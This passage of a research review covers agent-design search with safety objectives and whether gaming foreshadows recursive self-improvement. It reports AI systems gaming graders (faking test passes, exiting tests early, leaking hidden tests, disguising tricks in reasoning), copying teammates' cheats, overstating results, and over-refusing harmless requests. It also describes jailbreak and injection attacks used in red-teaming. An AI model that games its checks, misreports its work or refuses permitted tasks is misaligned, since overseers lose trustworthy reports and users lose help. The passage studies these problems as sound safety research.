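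Rosser and Foerster also conclude that unsafe designs are easier to find than safe ones, but their data support this only weakly. The least safe design from the search was barely worse than the least safe hand-made one, and the confidence intervals overlap. The design from the same search that scored highest on the reading task gave unsafe answers to 26 percent of the harmful prompts, fewer than any hand-made design.

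Rosser and Foerster's capability-only mode is a fairer test of whether unsafe designs arise without being asked for. It ran for 20 generations on each of three benchmarks without considering safety, and the researchers then tested the evolved designs on harmful prompts. Three hand-made designs answered 18–56 percent of the prompts safely, and the three evolved designs 39–58 percent. Three designs from Hu and colleagues' earlier search, which had also optimised only performance, answered 57–76 percent safely. Rosser and Foerster call the effect on safety insignificant, and these figures do not suggest a general decline.

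The effect of search on task score may depend on which steps the search adds, rather than always eroding safety, which would help explain why this result differs from AFlow's. A step that picks the fullest answer removes refusals, while a step in which one agent criticises another may add some. There is too little published evidence to predict whether a new search will increase or reduce safety, so a team has to measure it.

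### Testing safety before and after

The basic test is to compare the starting design with the winning design on the same held-out safety tests. These tests should match the work the agent will do, because a coding agent that refuses to write malware may still install a package without checking it. A team should therefore list the safeguards in the starting design and, for each one, include tests that fail if it is missing.

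Evaluators should also run the same tests on the base model without any agent design. If the model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests alone but 60 percent inside both the starting design and the winner, the starting design had already reduced safety before the search began. Testing the base model again at the end shows whether the provider has changed it in the meantime. A few candidates that the search rejected are a useful extra control. If they have lost as much safety as the winner, the extra steps probably caused the loss, and selection by score added little to it.

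Skipping the "before" test can be badly misleading. In the follow-up by Liu and colleagues, GLM-4.7 with a memory of past interactions acted unsafely in all ten sales cases and all ten customer-service cases. Without the memory, it already acted unsafely in eight of the sales cases but in none of the customer-service cases.

A baseline score from an earlier experiment isn't a safe substitute for running the baseline again. In *AgentBreeder*, a hand-made design called Role Assignment gave safe answers to 18 percent of harmful prompts in one experiment and apparently to about 54 percent in another, a gap far larger than the reported uncertainty. Whatever the cause, running the baseline and the new design in the same session, with the same prompts, settings and judge, avoids this problem.

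The number of tests needed depends on the smallest drop in the safety rate that would change a decision. The table assumes a starting safety rate of 50 percent and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop at the usual 5 percent significance level. Running both designs on the same tasks requires far fewer tests, provided the analysis compares results task by task. The last column assumes that the two designs get different results on a fifth of the tasks.

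| Loss to detect | Tasks per design, separate sets | Tasks in total, same set for both |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | about 90 | about 40 |
| 10 points | about 385 | about 155 |
| 5 points | about 1,560 | about 625 |

With 30 tasks per design and no task-by-task comparison, a test would reliably detect only a loss of roughly 35 points or more, so finding no loss does not rule out a smaller one. Liu and colleagues tested agents with 30 attacks before and after 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and concluded that the experience may not have made them less safe. For any single agent, however, 30 attacks would reveal only a large change.

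Rare but serious failures are even harder to rule out. An agent that deletes no files in 160 tests could still have a true deletion rate of nearly 2 percent.

Researchers should report refusals, harmful completions and success on harmless requests separately. A drop in refusals doesn't always mean a rise in harmful completions, because an agent may stop refusing and then produce code that doesn't work. Testing on harmless requests helps identify agents that look safe because they refuse nearly everything, as some designs in *AgentBreeder* did when the score rewarded safe answers.

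If the winning agent has become less safe, testing a few of its ancestors will show where the loss began. The team can then restore the missing check or remove the combining step and rerun both sets of tests. In the AFlow case, replacing the ensemble with a single answer would show how much the ensemble had raised the HumanEval score. If it added only a point or two, few teams would want to keep it, given the refusals lost.

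## Adding safety criteria to the search objective

Safety tests before and after a search show how much the search reduced safety, but only once the team has spent its budget. A team can instead measure every candidate's safety during the search and use the results to help decide which ones to keep. The team then needs a rule for comparing a more capable candidate with a safer one, and different rules can select different candidates from the same pool.

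### Five rules for combining two scores

Suppose each candidate has a function score F, the percentage of tasks on which its code works, and a security score S, the percentage on which its code withstands attack. Let w be a weight between 0 and 1.

- **Weighted sum:** choose the candidate with the highest wF + (1 − w)S.
- **Minimum threshold:** discard every candidate with S below a floor, then choose the highest F.
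- **Alternating objectives:** select on F in one round and on S in the next.
- **Pareto search:** discard a candidate only if another is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Leave the final choice until later.
- **Worst shortfall**, or the Tchebycheff rule: choose the candidate with the lowest value of max[w(F* − F), (1 − w)(S* − S)], where F* and S* are the best function and security scores any candidate has reached.

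The table applies these rules to three candidates. For the worst-shortfall rule, F* is 80 and S* is 85. Candidate A therefore falls 35 points short on security, and half of that is 17.5.

| Rule | A (80, 50) | B (70, 70) | C (60, 85) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 65 | 70 | 72.5 | C |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.75 | 72.5 | 70 | 66.25 | A |
| Security floor of 60 | rejected | 70 | 60 | B |
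| Worst shortfall, w = 0.5 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 10 | B |

An alternating search would rank A first in a function round and C first in a security round, so the result may depend on which round comes last. Pareto search keeps all three.

B has the highest weighted sum only if w is between 0.60 and 0.67. If B scored 68 on both measures, no weight would put it first, even though neither A nor C beats it on both. The worst-shortfall rule would still select it. Yu and colleagues note that, more generally, a weighted sum can miss whole stretches of a Pareto frontier when the frontier bends inwards.

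A gamed candidate can also distort the worst-shortfall rule, because the rule depends on the best scores so far. Suppose a gamed candidate reaches 100 on security and 20 on function. S* rises to 100, B's value becomes 15, C's stays at 10, and the rule now picks C. A reviewer who excludes a gamed candidate should therefore also recalculate the best scores.

None of these rules accounts for how often a candidate is both functional and secure on the same task. That share must lie between F + S − 100 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of F and S. For B, the range is 40 to 70 percent. Yu and colleagues report this joint rate but search on the separate scores so that the proposing model can see which property failed.

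### AgentBreeder's safety mode

Rosser and Foerster's AgentBreeder has a mode that rewards both capability and safety. It starts from seven hand-made designs and runs for 20 generations. In each generation, it scores the newest designs and groups the whole population by similarity, using a numerical summary of each design's name and code. It keeps the Pareto frontier of each group, so unusual designs are compared only with similar ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then makes ten new designs, each by altering one surviving design or combining two. The suggested alterations include adding an ethics overseer and a fail-safe that returns a default answer when it detects a harmful pattern.

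The researchers ran three searches, each with a different capability benchmark: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They measured safety on a part of SaladData that combines harmful requests with techniques for getting past a model's refusals. A language model judged each answer against principles Anthropic published for Claude.

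The paper reports an average safety uplift of 79.4 percent without showing the calculation. The figure matches the average relative gain of the three chosen designs, one per search, over the safest hand-made design, which gave safe answers to 40.8 percent of the prompts. The relative gains were 111, 107 and 21 percent (45.2, 43.6 and 8.4 percentage points).

| Search | Capability: hand-made range, chosen design | Safety: best hand-made, chosen design | Helpfulness: hand-made range, chosen design |
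|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 61.4–78.0, 62.0 | 40.8, 86.0 | 85.2–87.2, 83.6 |
| MMLU | 77.6–81.6, 84.0 | 40.8, 84.4 | 85.2–87.2, 76.0 |
| GPQA | 28.4–32.4, 36.8 | 40.8, 49.2 | 85.2–87.2, 86.8 |

Refusing more SaladData requests is a fault only if the design also refuses harmless ones. In the GPQA search, the safest design scored 95.2 percent on safety, but its helpfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of ordinary questions that people often get wrong, was 49.6 percent. Rosser and Foerster excluded it as a trivial solution. A design can refuse nearly every request that calls for a long answer and still keep its capability scores, because the capability questions ask for a letter or a short answer, while harmful requests usually call for a long one.

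Over-refusal may explain part of the gain in the MMLU search, where the chosen design lost about ten points of helpfulness. It doesn't explain the DROP result, because that design stayed almost as helpful as the hand-made ones. But the DROP design scored lower on reading than six of the seven hand-made designs, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that capability held steady or improved. The GPQA design had no such shortfall, but its safety gain was small enough that the confidence intervals overlapped. TruthfulQA is also a limited check for over-refusal, because it wasn't built to include harmless requests that look dangerous, which an over-cautious design is most likely to refuse.

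### How much the combination rule contributed in Harmony Harness

Harmony Harness uses the worst-shortfall rule with several weights at once and keeps a current best candidate for each weight. The proposing model edits one of these candidates, and the evaluator scores the result on function and security. The new candidate can replace the current best for up to two neighbouring weights if its worst shortfall is smaller. A candidate that leans towards security therefore doesn't have to beat one that leans towards function. At the end, the researchers compare the lower of each candidate's function and security scores and pick the candidate for which it is highest.

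Yu and colleagues compared this rule with others on the 30 search tasks from SecRepoBench, giving every search the same starting design and token budget. The last column shows the joint rate.

| Rule | Function | Security | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Worst shortfall, full system | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |
| Weighted sum | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Alternating objectives | 70.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
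| Security threshold | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Separate searches, combined afterwards | 60.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |

The lead of 76.7 over 70.0 is two tasks out of 30. The security lead over the weighted sum is six tasks, or roughly two standard errors if the scores are independent. All these scores come from the tasks that guided the searches, and the paper gives no held-out results for the other rules.

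The full system adds two components to the worst-shortfall rule. One confines each edit to a particular part of the agent and separates general methods from adjustments to one benchmark. The other is a planner that assembles a workflow for each task. The joint rate was 63.3 percent with the rule alone, 66.7 percent with the separated edits added, and 76.7 percent with the planner added as well. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule alone doesn't explain the gain.

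The difference between 70.0 and 63.3 doesn't show that the weighted sum is better, because the searches with rival rules had both extra components and the 63.3 run had neither. A weighted-sum search without those components would settle the question, but the paper doesn't include one.

SecRepoBench also seldom requires a trade-off between function and security. In a run with the rule alone, one third-generation candidate matched or beat every other candidate on both scores. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how the rules would perform when the two goals seriously conflict.

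### Results outside the search set

The held-out tests compare the full system with the starting design and with other search systems. On SecRepoBench, the joint rate rose from 50.0 percent for the starting design to 86.7 percent for the full system on familiar kinds of bug, and from 36.7 to 66.7 percent on unfamiliar ones. The gain over all 60 tasks is about four standard errors. On BaxBench, the joint rate rose from 42.9 to 62.4 percent on familiar kinds of task and from 42.9 to 53.6 percent on unfamiliar ones. The BaxBench gains are less certain because each set has only 28 tasks.

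The improvement also carried over between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SecRepoBench produced working and secure solutions for 57.1 percent of BaxBench's search tasks, compared with 42.9 percent for the starting design. On SecRepoBench, the agent evolved on BaxBench raised the rate from 46.7 to 70.0 percent. Agents from the Meta-Harness system did worse than the starting design in both directions.

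On CWEval, a third benchmark with 357 short programming tasks, the agent evolved on BaxBench produced secure code for 89.4 percent of tasks and working code for 89.9 percent. The same base model in Anthropic's Claude Code, with a single attempt, scored 73.9 and 91.9 percent. The evolved agent thus scored 15.5 points higher on security and 2 points lower on function, a trade that many teams would accept. Because Claude Code is a different agent, though, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search.

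What the search could edit seems to have mattered at least as much as the rule. With the same objectives and budget, the joint rate on held-out SecRepoBench tasks was 35.0 percent when the model rewrote the whole agent at once, below the starting design's 43.3 percent. It was 58.3 percent with separated edits and 76.7 percent with both separated edits and the planner. However, another table in the paper labels the 35.0 percent result as a run without feedback from the environment, so the rise from 35.0 to 58.3 percent may reflect two changes.

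### Searching against an attacker

A fixed set of attacks tests only the weaknesses its makers thought of. One remedy is to search for attacks as well as designs. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds to it. Here the designer commits to a system of several agents, and the attacker chooses an agent to take over so as to do the most harm. The designer tries to maximise

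q(a) + η × s(a′)

where q(a) is the expected quality of system a's work in normal use, s(a′) is its expected safety after the attacker's best response, and η is the weight on safety. The researchers set η to 1. This is a weighted sum, but its safety term describes an attack chosen for that particular design.

In each of 25 generations, GPT-5.1 proposes a system, and a second model makes 25 attempts to subvert it. GPT-5.1 then receives the five most damaging attacks and revises the system. Judge models rate quality and safety from 1 to 5. The table compares the starting designs, which already had common protections, with the designs that MaMa selected. The safety ratings are averages over the five most damaging attacks. The last column comes from a separate test that uses prescribed attack goals and fixed scoring rules instead of a judge.

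| Type of work | Safety rating under attack | Success of prescribed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 1.66 to 3.81 | 56.5% to 17.0% |
| Personal assistance | 1.53 to 3.75 | 39.5% to 15.0% |
| Financial articles | 2.46 to 4.26 | 9.0% to 5.1% |
| Code generation | 3.20 to 4.63 | 46.7% to 24.8% |

Quality stayed about the same for travel planning and rose in the other three. In many of the selected systems, an action requires several agents, with one requesting it, another drafting it and a third approving it. Most remained fairly safe when the attacker controlled up to three agents, although the search had allowed for only one.

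The judge and the fixed rules agreed, so the designs probably did not score well merely by exploiting the judge. The safety figures are still optimistic as worst-case estimates, because the true best response may be worse for safety than any that one model finds in 25 attempts. Each search took two to five days on a machine with two high-end graphics processors.

*Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evolves agent designs and attacks in separate stages. The agents read emails, web pages and documents that may contain planted instructions. The search first evolves agent designs against a benchmark's own attacks. It then evolves new attacks against designs that are both useful and secure, keeping an attack only if it achieves its aim while the agent still completes the user's task. The search for designs then resumes, with resistance to the new attacks as an extra objective.

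The search treats usefulness as a hard constraint, so a candidate can become a parent only if it keeps at least 80 percent of the starting design's successes on every measure of usefulness. To choose a parent from the qualifying candidates, the search replaces each score of s successes in n trials with a random draw from a Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) distribution, then picks from the Pareto frontier of the drawn values. The distribution is wide when n is small, so a lucky score on a few tasks has less influence than it would in an ordinary ranking.

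On the AgentDyn benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the base model, attacks succeeded in 282 of 560 trials (50.4 percent) against the starting design and 17 (3.0 percent) against the selected one. Completed user tasks in those trials rose from 202 to 219. With a different base model and no further search, attack success fell from 32.1 to 0.9 percent. On a second benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, the unsafe rate fell only from 82.6 to 62.0 percent, and helpfulness fell from 54.8 to 48.3.

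The comparison with published defences shows why the usefulness constraint matters. In Wang and colleagues' reproductions with GPT-4o-mini, one defence stopped every attack but completed none of the user tasks in the attacked trials, so a search on security alone would have ranked it first.

The evidence that evolved attacks improve the search is weaker. Two searches continued from the same point with the same budget, one with the new attacks and one without. With the new attacks, four of the 37 designs that were useful enough had an attack success rate below 6 percent, compared with one of 38 without them. Each search was run only once, and the difference is three designs. The headline results come from the same benchmark trials that guided the search, so the fall to 3.0 percent needs confirmation on new tasks.

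### Leaving the trade-off until the end

*MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses Pareto search so that nobody has to fix the weights in advance. For each user request, it evolves a short set of instructions for a fixed agent, rather than a reusable agent design. The instructions cover how to plan, use tools, check results and stop. The method makes seven attempts per request. The first uses the standard instructions, and each of two rounds of revision then adds three more, one aimed at task success, one at the quality of the agent's steps and one at safety.

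The method then discards any attempt that did worse than the first on task success or safety, and picks from the rest in a fixed order of priority. On 180 travel-planning requests with the Gemma model, the average task score rose from 0.748 to 0.844, and the risk score fell from 0.304 to 0.208. Results with two other models were similar. Selecting by an equal-weight sum instead gave almost the same risk score, 0.207, but a lower task score, 0.792.

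From the same Gemma searches, picking the safest stored attempt for each request would have cut risk to 0.063 but reduced the task score to 0.650. Picking the most successful attempt would have raised the task score to 0.871, with a risk of 0.247. With a weighted sum, changing the preference between safety and task success normally requires a new search.

This flexibility requires about seven times as many tokens as a single attempt. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that the approach may not suit irreversible actions, since choosing a safer attempt afterwards doesn't undo them.

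### Safety as a constraint or an objective

The case for a constraint is that some losses should be rejected whatever the gain. With w = 0.75, a weighted sum accepts any change that gains more than one point of function for every three points of security it loses. A team that would never knowingly approve such a trade should not use a formula that accepts it. A floor is also easier to explain and audit than a weight. It should be set relative to the starting design, as in *MOAE*, because a floor set relative to each parent can fall with every generation. For example, if each child may score two points lower than its parent, security can drop by twenty points over ten generations.

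A safety threshold stops rewarding safety improvements once a candidate has passed it, which is the argument for making safety an objective instead. Yu and colleagues offer this explanation for their threshold search, which ended with an agent that was secure on only one more task than at the start. They don't report where they set the threshold, so a higher one might have worked better. But if the threshold is too high for any candidate to reach yet, the search can't favor the candidates that come closer.

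Noise in the test scores weakens both approaches. With 30 tests, a candidate whose true security score is 50 percent has an 18 percent chance of passing a 60 percent floor. Among 80 such candidates, about 14 would pass, so the floor should apply to the finalists' scores on fresh tasks.

On present evidence, it seems best to use safety both as an objective during the search, so that candidates keep improving, and as a minimum score that finalists must meet. Usefulness needs a minimum score as well, or the search will find agents that are safe because they do nothing. Neither weighting safety in the objective nor requiring a minimum measured score is enough for actions that must never happen, so the team should remove the agent's ability to take them.

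### When the safety score is gamed

The main objection to all these rules is that a search will exploit a safety score just as it exploits a task score. This has already happened in AgentBreeder, which found trivial refusals, and in one Harmony Harness search, which reported perfect security for insecure code. A separate safety test also has the advantage that no candidate has been selected for passing it, and adding safety to the objective removes that advantage.

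Much of a measured safety gain can disappear on held-out tests. Yu and colleagues ran three other searches with security in their objective, each on two benchmarks. The average security gain was 15.5 points on the search tasks but 2.9 points on unfamiliar ones. Harmony Harness kept about half of its gain on each benchmark. The losses don't measure deliberate exploits, because some of them must come from luck and ordinary overfitting.

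The results were more encouraging when Jiang and colleagues re-scored their agents' attempts with an evaluator whose feedback the search had never used. Risk fell by 0.087 on this evaluator, compared with 0.096 on the original, so about nine-tenths of the reduction remained. This is weaker evidence if the two evaluators rely on the same warning signs, because they would then tend to agree.

New attacks test a design more harshly than new scorers do. The design that Wang and colleagues transferred to another base model let through 0.9 percent of the benchmark's attacks, but 15 of the 82 evolved attacks, or 18 percent. The starting design let through 58 of the 82. The search had therefore made the agent much safer, but the benchmark score greatly understated the remaining weakness. The evolved attacks had also helped guide the search, so even the 18 percent is not a held-out figure.

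The objection therefore justifies keeping some safety tests out of the search, but safety should still be part of the objective, since even half of a large gain is worth having. The final tests should use new tasks, a different kind of scorer and attacks that were not used in the search, because each can expose failures that the others miss.

### Properties without a usable test

Some properties, such as resistance to unknown attacks, cannot yet go into the objective because nobody has a score for them that a search could use. Jiang and colleagues point out that zero successful attacks means only that the tested attacks failed, and that adaptive attackers or attacks spread over a long conversation could still succeed.

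Rare disasters take too many tests to measure during a search. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent deletes the wrong data less than once in 10,000 tasks, a team would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. Testing 80 candidates to that standard would take 2.4 million runs.

None of the five searches measures how an agent behaves over months of use, as its memory fills with notes and its users come to rely on it. None tests whether an agent behaves the same way when nothing suggests it is being evaluated, or whether it would preserve its safeguards while rewriting its code. Until better tests exist, limiting the agent's permissions and requiring human approval is safer than relying on a stand-in score, such as a judge's rating of how trustworthy the code looks.

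## Whether gaming in agent search foreshadows risks of recursive self-improvement

In the searches described so far, an agent with a false score mostly wastes money. Several of the developers see these searches as a step towards recursive self-improvement, where the same fault could do much more harm. Researchers can agree about what happened in a particular run and still disagree about whether it is evidence about recursive self-improvement.

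### Three readings of the same cases

Zhang and colleagues treat the problem as an early warning. If a benchmark leaves out something people want, such as safety, they think the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations, while the code becomes harder for people to understand. They are confident their own experiments were never unsafe, but say scaled-up versions could be.

The warning is strongest for self-improvement searches, because the faulty agent also writes the next agent. Suppose a coding agent tends to report tests it never ran. When it adds a safeguard to its own code, it may report that the safeguard works without having tried it. Its child could then inherit both the habit and a broken safeguard. This doesn't require a malicious model or even a very capable one, since candidate 114 needed only a small edit to reach the top of its archive. A stronger model would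 have the same incentive and could make more far-reaching edits.

Others can reasonably see gaming as an ordinary engineering fault. Each of the well-documented exploits relied on a specific flaw, such as log markers in an editable file or a spreadsheet grader that ignored formulas. Where researchers repaired the grader, most of the false gains disappeared. The best evidence for this view is AIDE², although *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* doesn't claim that the problem is solved. AIDE² selects agents on private scores that they never see, and their gaming rate on outside tasks fell from 55 to 32 percent without any reward for honesty. If that result is typical, a more powerful search mainly needs a better evaluator, and engineers already know a good deal about building those.

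Present searches may also be too unlike recursive self-improvement to tell us much about it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* comes closest to this view, noting that evaluations of progress towards recursive self-improvement cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. The developers give further reasons. Zhang and colleagues left the base model and the search rules fixed, partly because changing them would have taken much more computing. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement and that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

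The best argument for this last position is that replacing the design would not undo misalignment that a system had trained into its own weights. When the weights are frozen, a search can only draw out behaviour that the base model is already capable of, and moving the model to a clean design undoes whatever the search amplified.

### Whether stronger models game more

If gaming is an early warning, one might expect stronger models to do it more. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same agent design. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR cautions that the prompts in an agent design can also affect the rate.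 OpenAI had to approve the published summary, so the summary is unlikely to exaggerate the problem.

Other results are less consistent. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested how often models copy gamed code. (This Hu is not the lead author of *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*.) They first trained small models on programming problems with a leaky grader. One learned to submit a configuration file that made failing tests appear to pass, and another learned to stop the test program early with a success code. Models without this training then read ten submissions from one of the trained models before solving a different problem. The table shows how often some of the models that read these submissions gamed the grader.

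| Model that read the examples | Source that used the configuration file | Source that stopped the tests early |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Most of the weaker models hardly ever copied the tricks, perhaps because they couldn't recognise or implement them. But GPT-5.5, a strong model, hardly copied them either, and Claude Opus 5 copied them much less often than Claude Opus 4.7. The count excludes submissions that contained a trick but still solved the problem correctly, which slightly lowers the rates for models that program well.

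The ranking of developers changes from one experiment to another. In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's successful cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. The OpenAI models in the same experiments cheated far more often after seeing a successful cheat.

A plausible explanation is that a model needs a certain level of skill to game a grader, and its training then largely determines whether it does. If so, gaming won't necessarily increase with every new model. The same results also suggest that the grader is not the only cause, because models facing the same leaky grader gamed it at rates ranging from almost zero to 85 percent.

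There is less evidence from search itself. In the Vesper experiments, the reviewer flagged only the stronger model's programs, but the experiments compared only two models. AIDE²'s falling rate doesn't show how gaming varies with the base model, because the search changed the agent design and not the base model. A better test would be to run the same self-improvement search, with the same flawed evaluator, on several base models and count the gamed candidates in each generation. No published study seems to have done this.

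### Passing gaming to other agents

An exploit could spread by imitation as well as inheritance if the agent that writes new candidates sees the exploit in an existing one and copies it. *Hyperagents* gives its agents many chances to do this, because they can read the whole archive of earlier agents and their results. The two studies of copying between agents help to estimate this risk, but their agents solve programming problems and are not themselves rewritten or selected by score.

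Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues arranged agents in a chain, where each agent read passing submissions from the one before it. Only the first agent read code from the source trained to game. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the gamed ones. On hard tasks, which the model solved at most half the time without seeing any examples, gaming persisted in several chains among agents that had not read the source's code. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trick of stopping the tests early became more common along the chain, and the justifications for it became more frequent and more persuasive.

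A little arithmetic explains why hard tasks favour gaming. Let x be the gamed share of passing submissions, k the number of examples that each agent reads, θ the chance that an agent games after reading exactly one gamed example, and u its success rate when it reads none. If x is small, an agent reads one gamed example with a probability of about kx. The gamed share in the next generation is therefore about

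x′ = (kθ / u) × x

Gaming spreads if kθ/u is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, where k is the number of examples, θ is the chance of copying, and u is the share of tasks that agents solve honestly. With five examples and a 5 percent chance of copying, kθ/u is 0.5 when agents solve half the tasks honestly and 2.5 when they solve a tenth, so gaming can start to spread even if the copying rate stays the same. A search on very hard tasks faces a similar problem because it has few honest successes to offset the false ones.

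Vaid ran 17 experiments, most of them on problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated. Rates this high are unlikely on tasks with sound tests, which an agent can pass without cheating.

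Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record (34 percent) still cheated. In another experiment, adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

This suggests that a reviewer who bars a gamed candidate from becoming a parent in agent search should also hide its code from the model that proposes changes. Otherwise, marking the code "rejected" may just show the model a method that raises the score. Vaid leaves open whether removing rejected work from the record would stop the spread, but trying it would take little effort.

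The tendency to cheat carried over less well than the code. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent after seeing an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. With 168 agents in each group, the standard error of this 7-point difference is about 5 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

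A new candidate in a search usually starts with a fresh model session, so it is closer to the agent that had only notes. In that case, most of the danger lies in code and records, which people can inspect and delete. This supports treating gaming as an engineering fault, at least while the model's weights stay frozen.

Agent search that keeps a model's weights frozen leaves out gaming learned through training, which is how Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues made their gaming agents. They gave four small models synthetic documents about how testing software works, then trained each for 500 steps with a reward for passing the leaky grader. All four learned to game it, although their instructions never mentioned doing so. In two of them, the written reasoning hid or disguised nearly every trick. In a separate set-up, instructions that prohibited the tricks delayed and reduced gaming but didn't prevent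 it.

Current agent searches do not include this kind of training, so they differ from a system that retrains itself. This difference is not reassuring about such a system, because training against a flawed grader made the models themselves more likely to game it.

### Editing the improvement procedure

A separate evaluator is a lasting remedy only if it can stay separate as the agent gains control over more of the search. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed prompt written by people tells a model how to propose changes. *Hyperagents* makes the proposal step editable too. It combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which can rewrite the whole program, including itself. The first meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the codebase.

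The researchers tested whether evolved meta agents had become better at making improvements. They took meta agents from earlier searches on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, stopped them from changing any further, and had each spend 50 rounds producing agents that grade mathematical proofs. The measure was

imp@50 = test score of the best new agent − test score of the starting agent

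The evolved meta agents achieved a median gain of 0.62, while the original meta agent achieved none. Transferring only the evolved task agent gave a gain of 0.10. The improvement procedure had therefore improved in a way that carried over to a new kind of task. But the starting grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to give valid answers.

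None of this required access to the evaluator. In the main experiments, agents could rewrite how they improved, but the evaluator, the tasks, the base model, the number of rounds and the rule for choosing parents were outside the code they could edit. The researchers kept them there partly to prevent gaming.

Keeping the official evaluator outside the agents' control doesn't protect every measurement that guides the search. The agents in *Hyperagents* also wrote notes for later generations and built tools to track their own performance. In one run, an agent's own check showed that its paper reviewer was accepting 99 percent of submissions, and accuracy rose from 49 to 63 percent after a correction. But later generations relied on the notes when deciding what to change, so a false note could misdirect them even if every official score was correct.

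A smaller experiment also let agents edit how parents were chosen. The search began by picking parents at random, and in each round the newest agent's code chose the next parents. Averaged over paper review and robot rewards, the median test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random selection throughout and 0.532 for the human-written rule. With five runs of each, none of the differences was statistically significant.

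An agent that chooses the parents can game the search by favouring its own descendants without changing any score, so even an accurate evaluator would not stop that lineage from spreading. The experiment wasn't designed to look for this, but anyone who lets agents edit parent selection should compare the chosen parents with those a fixed rule would have picked.

The boundary may also move, since *Hyperagents* proposes letting the system modify the evaluation procedure and eventually even its hardware. It suggests that the fixed tasks and evaluation signal may be why progress levelled off, which gives developers who want faster progress a reason to let the system change them. Zhang and colleagues mention a safer option, in which one part of the system stays unmodifiable and can evaluate and halt the rest. A separate evaluator is feasible in today's systems, but it will last only if developers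 keep choosing it over faster progress.

### The ignition test

Recursive self-improvement would be most dangerous if each improvement made the next one come faster. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes how Weco AI looked for this with an "ignition test". The researchers reasoned that progress can accelerate only if a discovered agent runs the search better than the agent that discovered it.

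In one arm of the experiment, the agent accepted at step 47 of the main run rewrote research agents. In the comparison arm, the company's human-built agent did this, as it had in the main run. Both arms started with the step-47 agent as the one to improve, and each consisted of three runs of 50 steps.

The mean final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. The discovered agent's arm reached its final level after about 20 steps, while the other arm took about 40. The researchers consider the result inconclusive because three runs per arm are too few. They do report that the discovered agent was not obviously worse at the job, which is notable given that people spent two years developing the human-built one.

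The final grades may not distinguish the two agents well. The main run had ended at 0.778, so perhaps the selection tasks leave little room for improvement above that level. A much better self-improver would then reach about the same grade, only faster. Comparing more runs at 10 or 20 steps would be a fairer test.

*Hyperagents* reports a similar result. After 200 rounds on proof grading, searches that began with evolved agents reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for searches that began from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. So nobody has shown that gains in these systems accelerate, but with only three or five runs per condition, modest acceleration would have been easy to miss.

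The ignition test could also have addressed the concern about amplified misalignment, but Weco reports only the private grade for the two arms. The researchers could have repeated their gaming test on the final agents to check whether a self-improved agent produces successors that game more than those of a human-built agent. That would test Zhang and colleagues' warning more directly than anything published so far.

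### Automated AI research in late 2026

Leading AI companies say that they are building automated AI researchers, which would be much closer to recursive self-improvement than these experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. The models had never seen the human method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Their best attempt achieved 15 percent of that method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the models overstated their results in their write-ups.

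This was one research problem. No search had selected the agents, so the overstatement must have come from the models or their instructions. A search that scored agents on their written reports would reward overstatement. AIDE² avoids this because it runs each solution and scores the result.

The low score is a reason to doubt that full recursive self-improvement has arrived, but it may soon be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the relevant abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. If so, the argument that present systems are too limited to be informative about recursive self-improvement will become weaker and harder to check.

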